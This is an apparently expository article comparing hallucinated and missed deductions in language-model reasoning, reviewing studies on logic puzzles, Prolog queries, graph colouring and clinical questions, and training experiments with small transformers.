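Li and colleagues use an odds ratio to measure how strongly each subtype is associated with wrong answers, comparing traces that contain the subtype with traces of the same length on the same task that lack it. If one in five traces without the subtype ends in a wrong answer, the odds are 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 2.90 would make the odds 2.9 to 4 for traces with the subtype, or about a 42% chance of a wrong answer. A second analysis compares attempts at the same problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems cannot create the association.

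The cost in tokens is the share of the trace spent in the region that an event opens, as the median over events.

| Subtype in ARBOR | Odds ratio of a wrong answer | Odds ratio within the same problem | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible derivation | 2.90 | 4.57 | 2.6% |
| False verdict | 1.70 | 1.19 | 0.4% |
| Premature finalization | 10.12 | 10.25 | 4.9% |
| False rejection | 0.87 | 1.03 | 37.5% |
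| Branch abandonment | 1.07 | 0.83 | 20.8% |
| Subgoal abandonment | 1.24 | 1.18 | 46.7% |

An **infeasible derivation** is a result that the established results do not permit, so it covers invented facts, invented rules and missing premises. It has the most convincing link with wrong answers, because the link gets stronger when traces are compared within the same problem. The link between false verdicts and wrong answers weakens in that comparison, and its uncertainty interval then includes 1, the value that indicates no association.

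The odds ratio of 10.12 for **premature finalization** is high partly because of how the label is defined. It applies when a model commits to an answer that fails the acceptance test, so a trace with a wrong final answer can receive it almost by definition. Among commitments that the model later revised, the odds ratio is 2.11. The name also misleadingly suggests impatience, when 66% of these commitments in the 24 Game rested on a chain that already contained an infeasible derivation.

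### Why unsupported steps lead to wrong answers

If a reasoner misses a valid conclusion in one round of forward chaining, it can still derive it in the next, because the same rule still applies. But forward chaining never removes conclusions, so one that doesn't follow stays once it has been added. A language model can retract a step, but it has to detect the mistake first.

Qwen3-8B never checked 59% of its infeasible derivations on ZebraLogic, 44% in the 24 Game and 40% on PlanBench. At the first later check, it caught only 5%, 24% and 31% of them, respectively, and accepted the rest. In one PlanBench trace, the model stacked a red block on an orange one and later picked up the orange block, which the rules forbid while the red block is on top. In its final check, the model looked at the goal and accepted the plan.

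The chain leading to the answer contained infeasible derivations for 35% of wrong answers on ZebraLogic, 65% in the 24 Game and 79% on PlanBench, compared with 15%, 1% and 13% of correct answers, respectively.

A single unsupported step is unlikely to affect the final answer. Only 6% to 14% of infeasible derivations, depending on the task, lay on the path to the committed answer. Lee and colleagues, who used a language model to label the steps, found a similar pattern in mathematics and science traces from three reasoning models. In those traces, 14.4% of erroneous steps fed into a wrong final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct one, and 79.6% played no part in the answer. But long traces contain many unsupported steps, and just one on the path can make the answer wrong.

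Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about checking. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time, so models often "corrected" steps that were already right. These figures exclude errors that the model never questioned, which were the larger problem for Qwen3-8B.

### Why abandoned branches mostly cost tokens

Abandoning a branch adds nothing false to the trace. The model can return to it, as Qwen3-8B did after 71% of abandonments in the 24 Game, 43% on ZebraLogic and 22% on PlanBench, or it can find another way to a solution. This would explain why the pooled odds ratio is close to 1. The association differed between tasks, however. Abandonment was associated with fewer wrong answers in the 24 Game and more on PlanBench, where the model returned least often.

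Earlier work portrayed abandonment more negatively. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for it and measured how inefficiently models used tokens, but only within incorrect answers. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found more hasty switching in incorrect answers than in correct ones, but it also found more on harder problems, so difficulty may cause both the switching and the errors. Many switches are also sensible. By ARBOR's test, half of those marked by words such as "alternatively" left a branch that could no longer succeed.

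The gap between 20.8% and 2.6% is partly due to how Li and colleagues count tokens. For an abandonment, they count everything the model writes until it returns to the branch, or until the end of the trace if it never does. For an infeasible derivation, they count only later steps at that node or below it. The 20.8% also includes the work that eventually led the model to the answer, so not all of it is wasted.

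When length is limited, wasted tokens can also keep a model from reaching an answer. The odds ratios for wrong answers exclude traces that ran out of tokens, which made up 27% of all traces on ZebraLogic, far more than the wrong answers did. A separate comparison of truncated and completed traces found no added risk from branch abandonment, but it adjusts for length, and abandonment would cause truncation by making traces longer. The finding that abandonment wastes tokens but doesn't reduce correctness holds for traces that had room to finish.

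Abandoning a complete correct solution does more obvious damage. Between 15% and 31% of failed traces, depending on the task, contained such a solution at some point. In failed 24 Game traces where the model found one and then looked elsewhere, it ended with a wrong answer in 54% of cases and ran out of tokens in another 34%. The odds ratio for this behaviour across all traces is only 0.08, but the behaviour can occur only in traces where the model has already found a correct solution.

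### False rejection belongs to both classes

In a false rejection, the model rules out a branch that could still succeed and gives a false reason. Li and colleagues sort errors by what is wrong with the step, so they class this as an unsupported deduction. The claim "this case is impossible" does not follow from anything the model has established. In abandonment, the model leaves a branch without claiming that it is impossible.

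A false rejection, however, has the effect of an omission, because the model stops looking where a solution exists and rarely reconsiders. It re-entered 21% of wrongly rejected branches on ZebraLogic, 18% in the 24 Game and 1.5% on PlanBench, far lower rates than for branches it had merely abandoned. This helps explain the high token share of 37.5%, since the count usually runs to the end of the trace. It also explains why false rejection has an odds ratio (0.87) similar to that of abandonment, even though it is grouped with infeasible derivations.

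Here, a false rejection is one hallucinated deduction that causes missed deductions. It is reasonable to record both without treating them as independent mistakes.

### When a missed deduction costs the answer

Every problem in the ARBOR experiments has a solution, so a model that has not found one should keep searching. An omission then lengthens the search. If "unprovable" or "impossible" is an acceptable answer, the model can stop after an omission and wrongly give that answer.

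Heyman and Zylberberg saw this in graph colouring, where a model must give each point one of a few colours so that no two connected points match, or say that this is impossible. Most errors by six reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 were declarations that colourable graphs were uncolourable, often after the model invented a connection and so added a constraint. In one version of the task, 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false "uncolourable" answers would have been right if the invented connections had existed. The same was true of only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort, so invented connections were far from the only cause.

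JustLogic also accepts "uncertain" as an answer, and models choose it too readily. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, was right on 95.6% of uncertain statements but only 86.9% of true and 83.2% of false ones. The published rates imply that when it got a true or false statement wrong, it nearly always answered "uncertain", which means it missed a deduction that would have settled the question.

In this test, true and false statements appear in the premises but uncertain ones do not, and a rule that uses such surface clues without any reasoning scores 79.6%. This flaw could inflate accuracy on uncertain statements, but it does not easily explain why a model would answer "uncertain" about a statement that does appear in the premises.

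In some of these misses, the model seems to have stopped early. On the problems with the largest proofs, o1 answered "uncertain" 90% of the time, and Chen and colleagues noticed that its responses were often shorter than on problems with medium proofs. But only ten problems were that large, and o1 does not reveal its full chain of thought, so it may have searched for a long time before giving a short response.

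## Which error is more common in large language models

Neither error is more common in every setting. Researchers mostly found hallucinated deductions when they checked proofs written by models from 2024, but mostly found missed deductions when they asked models from 2026 whether thousands of facts and rules supported a query. The task and the way of counting errors changed along with the models.

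### Written proofs in 2024

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models problems adapted from SimpleLogic. Each problem asked for a proof of one conclusion, and every conclusion was provable. The model had to write out the derivation and identify the fact or rule used at each step, and it got credit only if the whole proof was valid.

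Researchers wanted to know whether the order of the rules affects a model, even though it doesn't change the logic. They scored each ordering by how closely it matched the order in which the proof uses the rules. The score, τ, is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Researchers sorted failed proofs into three categories. In a **wrong refutation**, the model claims that a provable conclusion cannot be proved, which is a missed deduction. In a **rule hallucination**, it produces a rule that the problem does not contain. In a **fact hallucination**, it produces a fact that is neither in the problem nor proven. The last two count as hallucinated deductions because the model either invents a premise or takes an unsupported step.

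The breakdown of errors covers 200 problems, each in five different orders. Every proof needs 12 rules, and the problems contain no others. These are some of the results, with the two kinds of hallucination added together:

| Model | Order of the rules | Valid proof | Missed | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | proof order (τ = 1) | 96.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | random (τ = 0) | 82.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% |
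| PaLM 2-L | proof order (τ = 1) | 88.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | random (τ = 0) | 65.5% | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | random (τ = 0) | 0.5% | 55.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | partly shuffled (τ = 0.5) | 0.0% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | random (τ = 0) | 0.0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that fact hallucination is typically the most common error for all four models. Hallucinations outnumber wrong refutations in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and order. The exceptions are Gemini 1.0 Pro at τ = 0.5 and GPT-3.5-turbo at all three intermediate orders (τ = 0.5, 0 and −0.5). In these four settings, the models produced valid proofs for at most 2% of the problems. The margins for GPT-3.5-turbo are also fairly small. At τ = 0, it made 110 wrong refutations and 84 hallucinations, a gap that could arise by chance even if the two errors were equally likely.

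GPT-4-turbo was nearly another exception at τ = 0.5, with 10.5% wrong refutations and 13.5% hallucinations. In one published example, it had to show that Alice is "wozz", which follows from her being "fum". It derived both when the rules were in proof order. When they were shuffled, it wrote that it had found no clear path to "fum" and gave up, although the problem contained the rule "If kere and wope, then fum" and both premises were provable.

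The percentages describe failed proofs, and each failed proof has one label. If a model invents a fact on line 3 of a proof and stops short on line 10, the proof contains both errors but is counted under only one.

The hallucinations in this table are also milder than the word suggests. Each proof uses all 12 available rules, so every proposition in those rules is provable. If a model asserts one of them too early, the step fails the local check but passes the global one. Counting only facts outside the closure as hallucinations might therefore have given a far lower total for the same proofs, perhaps lower than the number of wrong refutations.

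Final answers alone would have revealed only the wrong refutations, because every conclusion was provable.

### Deep queries in 2026

Short problems of this kind have become much easier for language models. Vompa and Tammet measured accuracy above 90% for Qwen 3 with written reasoning, up to depth 6, on both randomly generated and layered problems. They included a single example step in the prompt and set a limit of 10,000 tokens. The prompt also warned that a rule applies only if all its premises are among the known facts, which may have prevented some hallucinated deductions. Vompa and Tammet did not divide Qwen's remaining errors by type, so it is unclear whether hallucinated or missed deductions were more common. Their figure measures correct answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of valid proofs in the 2024 test.

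*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested much deeper problems. Prolog is a programming language in which programs consist of facts and rules. The rules in this test are definite clauses with variables. For example, a rule might be that an employee may access a system if the employee is approved for it and has completed security training. Each kind of conclusion has only one rule, so a model never has to choose between possible proofs.

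The researchers generated 100 programs for every even depth from 0 to 22. Each program had one provable query and one unprovable query. They made the unprovable query by copying the facts the proof needs and altering one of them. This gave 2,400 queries, half of them provable at every depth, so base rates cannot explain a bias towards either answer.

All eight models, which their developers released between February and April 2026, did well on shallow queries. Beyond depth 10, the accuracy of several fell to about 50%, which is chance level. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate at greater depths than the others but was down to 67% at depth 20. As depth increased, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 answered "unprovable" more and more often, whether or not that was correct, and GPT-5.5 did the same to a lesser degree. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries.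 It correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so it wrongly accepted at most nine.

The traces give some idea of how the models missed these deductions. Al-Negheimish and colleagues had GPT-5.5 extract the reason for each failure and checked a tenth of the results by hand. In the summaries of GPT-5.5's own reasoning, the chain usually began correctly, but the model then treated a necessary fact as missing, or as unsupported by any rule, when the program did contain that fact or rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's traces had the same fault.

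Many of the correct rejections had the same fault. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at depth 22, but it identified the altered fact in only 34 of them. In 21 cases it wrongly attributed the failure to a provable fact, in 15 its argument was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave no reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 11% of the traces behind correct rejections mentioned the altered fact. These models missed deductions on both kinds of query, but on the unprovable ones the mistake led to the right answer.

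Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect give up when the proof becomes too long. Their output lengths support this. At depth 22, a typical program has about 2,400 rules and is 62,000 tokens long. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average, well below their limit of 64,000. That is about eight tokens per rule, hardly enough to write out the proof. The two Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, which is a failure but neither a hallucinated nor a missed deduction.

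The design of the problems would cause many wrong rejections even if a model never gave up. A proof at depth 22 needs roughly 3,000 facts, and it fails if the model overlooks any one of them. An unprovable query has a single gap, and an invented fact changes the answer only if it fills that gap. If a model had a 0.1% chance of overlooking each needed fact and a 0.1% chance of inventing the fact that would fill a gap, it would wrongly reject about 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of the provable queries and wrongly accept about 0.1% of the unprovable ones. Its answers would make it look very cautious even though it was equally likely to make either error at any one point.

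Models often overlook facts. In a second experiment, the researchers asked queries of different depths about the same programs, so text length did not vary with depth. A query of depth 0 only requires checking whether the program states a certain fact. Four open models averaged 99% on such queries when the program was about 130 tokens long, but only 86% when it was 2,600 tokens long. With the longer text, accuracy fell further as depth increased, to 68% at depth 10. Both text length and proof depth therefore contribute to errors.

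*Certify What You Plant* (2026) also separates depth from length, using problems in which every step of the proof is mandatory. It reports that on problems with fewer than 15 premises, the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 58% for proofs of up to 7 steps to 17% for proofs of 13 or more. More reasoning effort barely helped. These figures confirm that depth is hard for models, but they do not count hallucinated and missed deductions separately.

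Nobody appears to have published a step-by-step count of both errors that compares frontier models' traces on rule problems with the closure. The closest available substitute is the Prolog test's results, split by answer. That test would not detect a model that reached a provable query through an invented fact, which was the most common failure in 2024. The 2024 and Prolog results can therefore both be right, and some of the apparent change from hallucinated to missed deductions may come from scoring answers instead of proofs.

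### Graph colouring, where "impossible" needs a proof

A model answers "unprovable" in a rule problem when it has found no proof, whereas "impossible" in graph colouring means that every colouring breaks some constraint. A wrong "impossible" is therefore both a missed solution and an unsupported claim, like the false rejections described earlier.

The reasoning models that Heyman and Zylberberg tested erred mainly by claiming that a colourable graph could not be coloured. The main test set has 500 graphs, each with eight points and four available colours, and 306 of them are colourable. Heyman and Zylberberg presented each graph both as a mathematical problem and as a story about friends who don't want to wear the same colour shirt, and they asked each version five times. For almost every model, false claims of impossibility outnumbered both invalid colourings and attempts to colour an uncolourable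 graph. False claims of impossibility also had the highest rate when each error was counted only over the problems where it was possible, so the larger number of colourable graphs does not explain the pattern.

The rates varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made errors on more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the story version. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, made no errors in 2,500 attempts at the mathematical version and two errors in the story version. On graphs with four points and two colours, no model had an error rate above about 2%.

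The invented connections described earlier tended to involve the last points in the list, most often points 6 and 7 of a graph numbered from 0 to 7. In the story version, the most common one was a friendship between George and Heather, the last two names.

Heyman and Zylberberg used this pattern to test whether the invented connections caused the errors. They built colourable graphs in which points 6 and 7 were not connected, but connecting them would make the graph uncolourable. For comparison, they used colourable graphs with the same number of connections but without this property. For most models, error rates were higher on the comparison graphs than on the original ones, and highest on the graphs with the property. This comparison is stronger evidence than the traces because it uses only final answers, whereas the traces may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

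There is less evidence about the opposite mistake, forgetting a connection. A model that forgets one may give the two connected points the same colour, but such invalid colourings were rare. Heyman and Zylberberg infer that models invent connections much more often than they forget them. That is plausible, but a model can also catch an invalid colouring by checking it against the list of connections before answering, while a claim of impossibility has no such quick check. Models may therefore forget connections more often than their final answers suggest.

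On harder graphs, with 12 points and six colours, the two strongest settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at high effort, still mostly erred by declaring colourable graphs impossible, although their overall error rates were no more than a few percent. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have to be tested on larger graphs to produce enough errors to compare.

### Questions about patients

Two medical studies reach opposite results about whether hallucinations or omissions are more common, which is a looser version of the same distinction. In both, a hallucination is roughly a claim that the patient's record does not support, and an omission is a failure to use or report something relevant. An omission is broader than a missed deduction because it need not involve inference.

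*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) groups 301 clinician-written questions about patients' records by the number of reasoning steps, or hops, each requires. Listing a patient's current allergies takes one hop, while summarising all the specialist consultations and flagging unresolved recommendations takes four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions without being asked to show its reasoning, and GPT-4o mini marked each answer as correct or assigned it one type of error.

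Claude's omissions rose from 52.3% of answers at one hop to 72.5% at four hops, while its hallucinations fell from 12.6% to 5.9%. The rise in omissions is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The fall in hallucinations is less certain because there were only 14 cases at one hop and 6 at four. GPT-4o's omissions rose similarly, from 56.8% to 81.4%.

Omissions also include refusals, some of which may have been justified. Basu cut each record to 8,000 characters, so a model that said it could not find the answer may have been right about the text it had. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy still declined from one hop to four when it was given four times as much text. Missing text therefore probably doesn't explain the decline, but this result does not show how many of the refusals were reasonable.

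In a preliminary run on 22 three-hop questions, the same model made 13 hallucinations and 3 omissions, whereas in the main run omissions outnumbered hallucinations at every number of hops. The marking model's labels also agreed with physicians' labels less often for hallucinations (73%) than for omissions (83%). The main run shows clearly how often the model failed to provide an answer, but the exact ratio of omissions to hallucinations is less certain.

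In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had four models reason step by step from hospital records to a diagnosis or a prediction of whether the patient would die. They then used OpenAI's o3 to look for errors in the reasoning traces. A trace could have more than one type of error.

| Model | Traces with a hallucination | Traces with an omission |
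|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4% | 3.0% |
| Me-LLaMA-70B | 27.5% | 87.8% |

Hallucinations were more common than omissions in the three general models. Me-LLaMA, a medical model, had about as many hallucinations as Llama-3.3 but far more omissions, and 96.8% of its traces were also incomplete. Its developers trained it mainly to answer medical questions, and it seems to have had trouble finding and organising the relevant parts of long records.

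A clinician reviewed a sample of 200 and confirmed about 97% of the hallucinations and 98% of the omissions that o3 had flagged. The review did not measure how many errors o3 overlooked. Since omissions are harder to spot than false claims, the low omission rates for the first three models may be underestimates.

Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A model that has to name a diagnosis cannot decline to answer, so if it lacks evidence, it may invent some. In Basu's test, the model could respond that the record did not contain the answer, and the marking model would count that as an omission.

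### What favours each error

The same features recur in the logical tasks, as this comparison shows:

| Task | What a negative answer means | What the evaluators scored | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a provable conclusion | The model gives up, which is always wrong | The whole proof | Hallucinated, with a few exceptions |
| Deep Prolog queries | The model found no proof, which is right half the time | The answer | Missed |
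| Graph colouring | The model claims that no solution exists | The answer, with a search for invented connections | Hallucinated |
| Questions about records | The model declines or fails to answer | The answer | Omission |
| Diagnosis and prediction | A refusal is not a valid answer | The reasoning | Hallucinated, in three of four models |

Models seem particularly prone to invention when they are given the conclusion to prove. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes an audit of eight failed proofs, all of which failed because of "premise smuggling", where the model relies on an assumption it has neither stated as such nor justified. The audit also looked for fabricated citations, silent changes to the problem, and unjustified leaps from local results to a global one, but none of these caused a failure. Eight proofs are too few to estimate how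 common premise smuggling is in general, but they show why it can be hard to spot, since most of the proof may be correct except for one sentence on which everything else depends.

The made-up intermediate steps in *LogicGraph*, described earlier, fit this pattern. But Wu and colleagues found that the models also tended to settle early on one line of argument, and that the share of valid proofs they found fell sharply as the proofs got deeper. An evaluator could therefore conclude that these models hallucinate or that they miss deductions, depending on whether the evaluator examined the steps or counted the proofs the models failed to find.

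Instructions can reduce one error while increasing the other. When Basu told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work through four explicit steps, hallucinations fell from 9.6% of all answers to 0.3%, but omissions rose from 58.8% to 76.1% and accuracy fell from 24.6% to 19.3%. Basu argues that this trade-off is still worthwhile in a hospital, because a clinician who gets no answer will look further, while one who gets a confident false answer may not. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many useful answers the clinician loses and whether someone has time to look further.

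Models with similar answer accuracy can also differ in the quality of their reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) translated 10,830 chains of reasoning from ten models into formal logic and checked them with a theorem prover. Reasoning models wrote more coherent chains than general models, even though both groups' answers were about equally accurate. In one example, GPT-4o reached the correct conclusion through valid reasoning, while GPT-3.5-Turbo reached it through two unsupported steps and a third that contradicted the premises.

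## How attention masks and training data change the balance

Comparisons between published language models can't show why one error outnumbers the other, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. Vompa and Tammet avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch and changing one component at a time. A different attention mask reduced both errors, but hallucinated deductions still outnumbered missed ones. The two errors became about equally common only when the models also trained on pairs of similar problems with opposite answers.

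### The model and its training problems

The standard model in the experiment has 8 layers and represents each token as a list of 256 numbers. Its design follows Llama 3, Meta's open language model, but it has only about 2.2 million parameters. That figure excludes feed-forward blocks, which Vompa and Tammet treated as optional. These blocks process each token separately after attention has collected information from other tokens. Training one model takes about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

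The model reads each proposition as a single token, not as an English sentence. Learned markers, added to the numbers that represent the token, give the proposition's role. In the rule "a gives b", the token for a carries the markers for "rule" and "premise", and the token for b carries those for "rule" and "conclusion". This format removes most opportunities to misread the problem, so the remaining errors are more likely to be errors of logic. Large language models have no such markers and must work out the roles from the wording.

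All the training problems are random rule graphs from a generator that Zhang and colleagues call Rule-Priority. It picks between 5 and 30 propositions, then up to four rules and one fact for each proposition. To write a rule, it draws two to four different propositions and makes the last one the conclusion. It also draws the query at random and computes the answer by forward chaining. The basic training set has 700,000 problems, half of them provable, with depths from 0 to 6.

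The shifted test problems are the layered ones from earlier sections. Their generator, Label-Priority, labels the propositions true or false before it creates the rules. It arranges the propositions in levels, with at least one true and one false proposition in each. Each proposition above the lowest level gets a rule whose premises all come from the level below and have the same label as the conclusion. The true propositions in the lowest level become the facts. Finally, the generator adds at most three distractor rules per proposition, drawn from all levels, and discards any that would derive a false proposition from true premises.

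Both generators produce problems with the same logic, so a model that had learned forward chaining should do equally well on either. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT did much worse on problems from the generator it had not been trained on. After training on random problems, it answered 95.5% of new random problems correctly at depth 6 but only 57.3% of layered ones. After training on layered problems, it scored 99.9% on layered problems at depth 2 and 53.0% on random ones. When they trained BERT on both kinds, it did well on both but fell to 55.2% at depth 6 on a slightly altered version of the layered problems. The more varied training data had taught it more patterns, but not the procedure that covers all of them.

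### Why counting rules works in training

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to a property of logic. Extra rules can add conclusions but never remove them, so a problem with many rules is more likely to have a provable query. In their random problems, well over half of the queries were provable when there were more than 40 rules. A model could therefore guess the answer from the number of rules without applying any of them.

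Vompa and Tammet measured the Pearson correlation between several such features and the answer in their own data. This correlation is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 for no straight-line relationship and −1 for a perfect inverse one. The table also shows the correlations after they added the modified copies described below.

| Feature of the problem | Random problems | Modified copies | Both together | Layered problems |
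|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 | 0.090 |
| All appearances of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 | −0.068 |
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 | 0.416 |
| Rules with the query as a premise | 0.259 | −0.254 | 0.003 | −0.166 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 0.437 |

The correlation of 0.486 arises because each rule that concludes the query is another possible way to prove it. A model that counted these rules and ignored their premises would often be right on random problems, but the count is almost useless on layered ones. The ratio of rules to facts is even more misleading, since a high ratio correlates with "unprovable" in the training problems and with "provable" in the layered ones.

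These correlations concern the final query, but the generator picks that query at random from all the propositions, so roughly the same pattern should hold for the other propositions a trace might deduce. A proposition with many rules leading to it is more likely to be provable, and so more likely to appear in a correct trace. If a model relies on that pattern when it writes the next fact, it will sometimes assert a conclusion before establishing the premises.

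Layered problems give such a model many chances to go wrong, because every false proposition above the lowest level has at least one rule that concludes it. Mistakes may also spread from level to level. The main rule for a false proposition has only false premises, so once the model has wrongly derived one false proposition, a single-premise rule can lead it to another in the next level up. Each later step in such a chain would be an inherited error. This would help explain why hallucinated deductions dominated, though Vompa and Tammet do not test it directly.

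### Making a near-copy with the opposite answer

The remedy, which Vompa and Tammet call the r2 heuristic, pairs each training problem with a near-copy that has the opposite answer. A program makes each copy by swapping rules and facts. Surface features such as the number of rules should stay almost the same, so they no longer help to predict the answer.

The small theory from earlier sections can illustrate both directions. Its facts are a and b, and its rules are "a and b give c", "c gives d", "d and e give f", "f gives g" and "b gives h".

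The query d is provable, so the program has to break the proof. Suppose it removes "c gives d". To hide the change, it adds another rule that concludes d but does not restore the proof, such as "g gives d". Now d requires g, g requires f, and f requires both d and e. Nothing supplies e, so d is unprovable. The theory still has five rules, and one of them still concludes d.

The problem is unprovable when the query is g, so the program has to create a proof. It adds a rule that concludes g from premises that match the problem's logical depth, which is 2 here. The proposition d has that depth, so the program can add "d gives g". It then removes the old rule for g, "f gives g". Forward chaining now derives g in round 3.

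| Problem | Rules in total | Rule that concludes the query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query d, original | 5 | c gives d | provable |
| Query d, modified | 5 | g gives d | unprovable |
| Query g, original | 5 | f gives g | unprovable |
| Query g, modified | 5 | d gives g | provable |

All four problems have the same number of rules. To tell them apart, a model has to determine whether the premise of the concluding rule can be derived.

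Real training problems are harder to alter, because random graphs often contain several proofs of the same query. For a provable problem, the program therefore makes up to 100 changes, each time giving priority to the removal that leaves the deepest chain of deductions. It may remove several rules that the query doesn't depend on before it breaks the last proof. It tries to replace a removed rule 80% of the time and a removed fact 90% of the time. The percentages are below 100 because some problems can't be made unprovable if every removed item is replaced. For example, if a problem's five propositions are all facts, replacing each removed fact with another would change nothing. If the program can't make a problem unprovable, it keeps the original.

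Perfect copies would have the same features as the originals and the opposite answers, so their correlations would have the same size and the opposite sign. Mixing equal numbers of copies and originals would then bring every correlation to zero. The correlation for the number of rules comes close, at 0.277 in the originals, −0.247 in the copies and 0.019 in the mixture. For rules that conclude the query, the correlation in the copies is only −0.270, so a correlation of 0.131 remains in the mixture. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from this feature accounts for about 24% of the variation in the answers before mixing and 2% after.

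The figure for the ratio of rules to facts improves only slightly, from −0.139 to −0.100. The ratio was a weaker clue to begin with, but it is misleading on layered problems.

### What a close pair demands of a linear model

Vompa and Tammet also give an argument for why near-copies discourage shortcuts. Let φ(x) be a list of surface features of problem x, such as the number of rules and the number of times the query appears. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get the score w·φ(x), and answers "provable" if the score is high enough.

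Now take two paired problems, C₁ and C₂, and write Δφ for the difference between their features, φ(C₁) − φ(C₂). The classifier must give them different answers. If it is to do so with some margin ε, their scores must differ by at least that amount:

|w·Δφ| ≥ ε

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large the left side can be. It is at most the length of w multiplied by the length of Δφ:

|w·Δφ| ≤ ||w|| ||Δφ||

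Combining the two gives

||w|| ≥ ε / ||Δφ||

The more alike the two problems are, the larger the weights have to be to separate them. With a margin of 1, a feature difference of length 5 requires weights of length at least 0.2, while a difference of 0.1 requires at least 10. Standard training methods penalise large weights, so they discourage this solution. It is also fragile, because with weights of length 10, an accidental difference of 0.5 between two unrelated problems could move the score by as much as 5, five times the margin. In the worked examples above, the two counts are identical within each pair, so no weights on those counts could separate the two problems.

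The bound holds for linear classifiers, but a transformer is nonlinear and could, for instance, learn to recognise which problems are modified copies and apply the old correlation only to the others. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge this possibility. Zhang and colleagues had already argued that logic problems may contain countless statistical features and that removing them all at once is infeasible, so one set of swaps probably did not remove them all.

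Better evidence that the r2 pairs removed something the models had been using comes from a causal model trained to answer directly, with no written reasoning. It got 87.9% of random problems right when trained without r2 pairs and 55.7% when trained with them. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depended entirely on shortcuts had nothing left to learn from, but the pairs may simply have made training harder. Models that wrote out their steps did not have this difficulty, and r2 pairs raised the causal one's accuracy on random problems from 95.4% to 99.1%.

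### What happened to the two errors

To compare the errors, Vompa and Tammet trained models with each mask, with and without r2 pairs. All of them learned from random problems and then wrote traces for layered ones. The results in outline were:

| Mask | Without r2 pairs | With r2 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | many errors, with hallucinated deductions dominant | fewer hallucinated deductions |
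| Bidirectional prefix | fewer of both errors, but hallucinated deductions still dominant | hallucinated and missed deductions about equally common |

The mask and the training data plausibly affect different parts of the problem. A bidirectional prefix mask lets the model combine a rule with facts and rules that come later in the text, which should help it find applicable rules and reject inapplicable ones. The mask does not change the statistical pattern that favours asserting too much, but the r2 pairs weaken it, which would explain why they mainly reduce hallucinated deductions. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. For example, it does not show whether the hallucinated facts were the ones with many rules leading to them.

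Vompa and Tammet give the breakdown only in charts, so the size of each change is uncertain. They also report no significance test for the balance and do not say how many training runs the charts represent. The charts therefore show at most that the two kinds of error are about equally common in the model with both changes.

### Balance and accuracy

A model can have balanced errors and still make many of them. Suppose one model hallucinates 40 deductions and misses 10, while another hallucinates 30 and misses 30. The second is balanced but makes 60 errors, while the first makes 50. A change that only caused more missed deductions would also improve the balance of a model that hallucinates more deductions than it misses.

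The accuracies on layered problems show why this matters. They are for models that write traces, on problems with up to 30 propositions and depths up to 6. Besides the mask and the r2 pairs, Vompa and Tammet varied feed-forward blocks and joint training, in which the model learns to answer each problem both directly and with a trace. Both outputs use the same problem statement, but neither can use the other.

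| Other components | Causal mask, no r2 | Prefix mask | r2 pairs | Prefix mask and r2 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Joint training | 90.4% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 89.8% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 97.5% |
| Both | 83.4% | 93.5% | 83.0% | 95.5% |

In the first row, the prefix mask and the r2 pairs each bring a large gain, but using both is no better than using either alone. The model with both gets 6.8% of problems wrong, compared with 5.5% for the causal model with r2 pairs. It is unclear from the appendix whether its error charts describe these models or the ones with joint training. If they describe these models, the better-balanced one has slightly more wrong answers, but if they describe the jointly trained ones, it has fewer than half as many, 2.6% compared with 6.0%.

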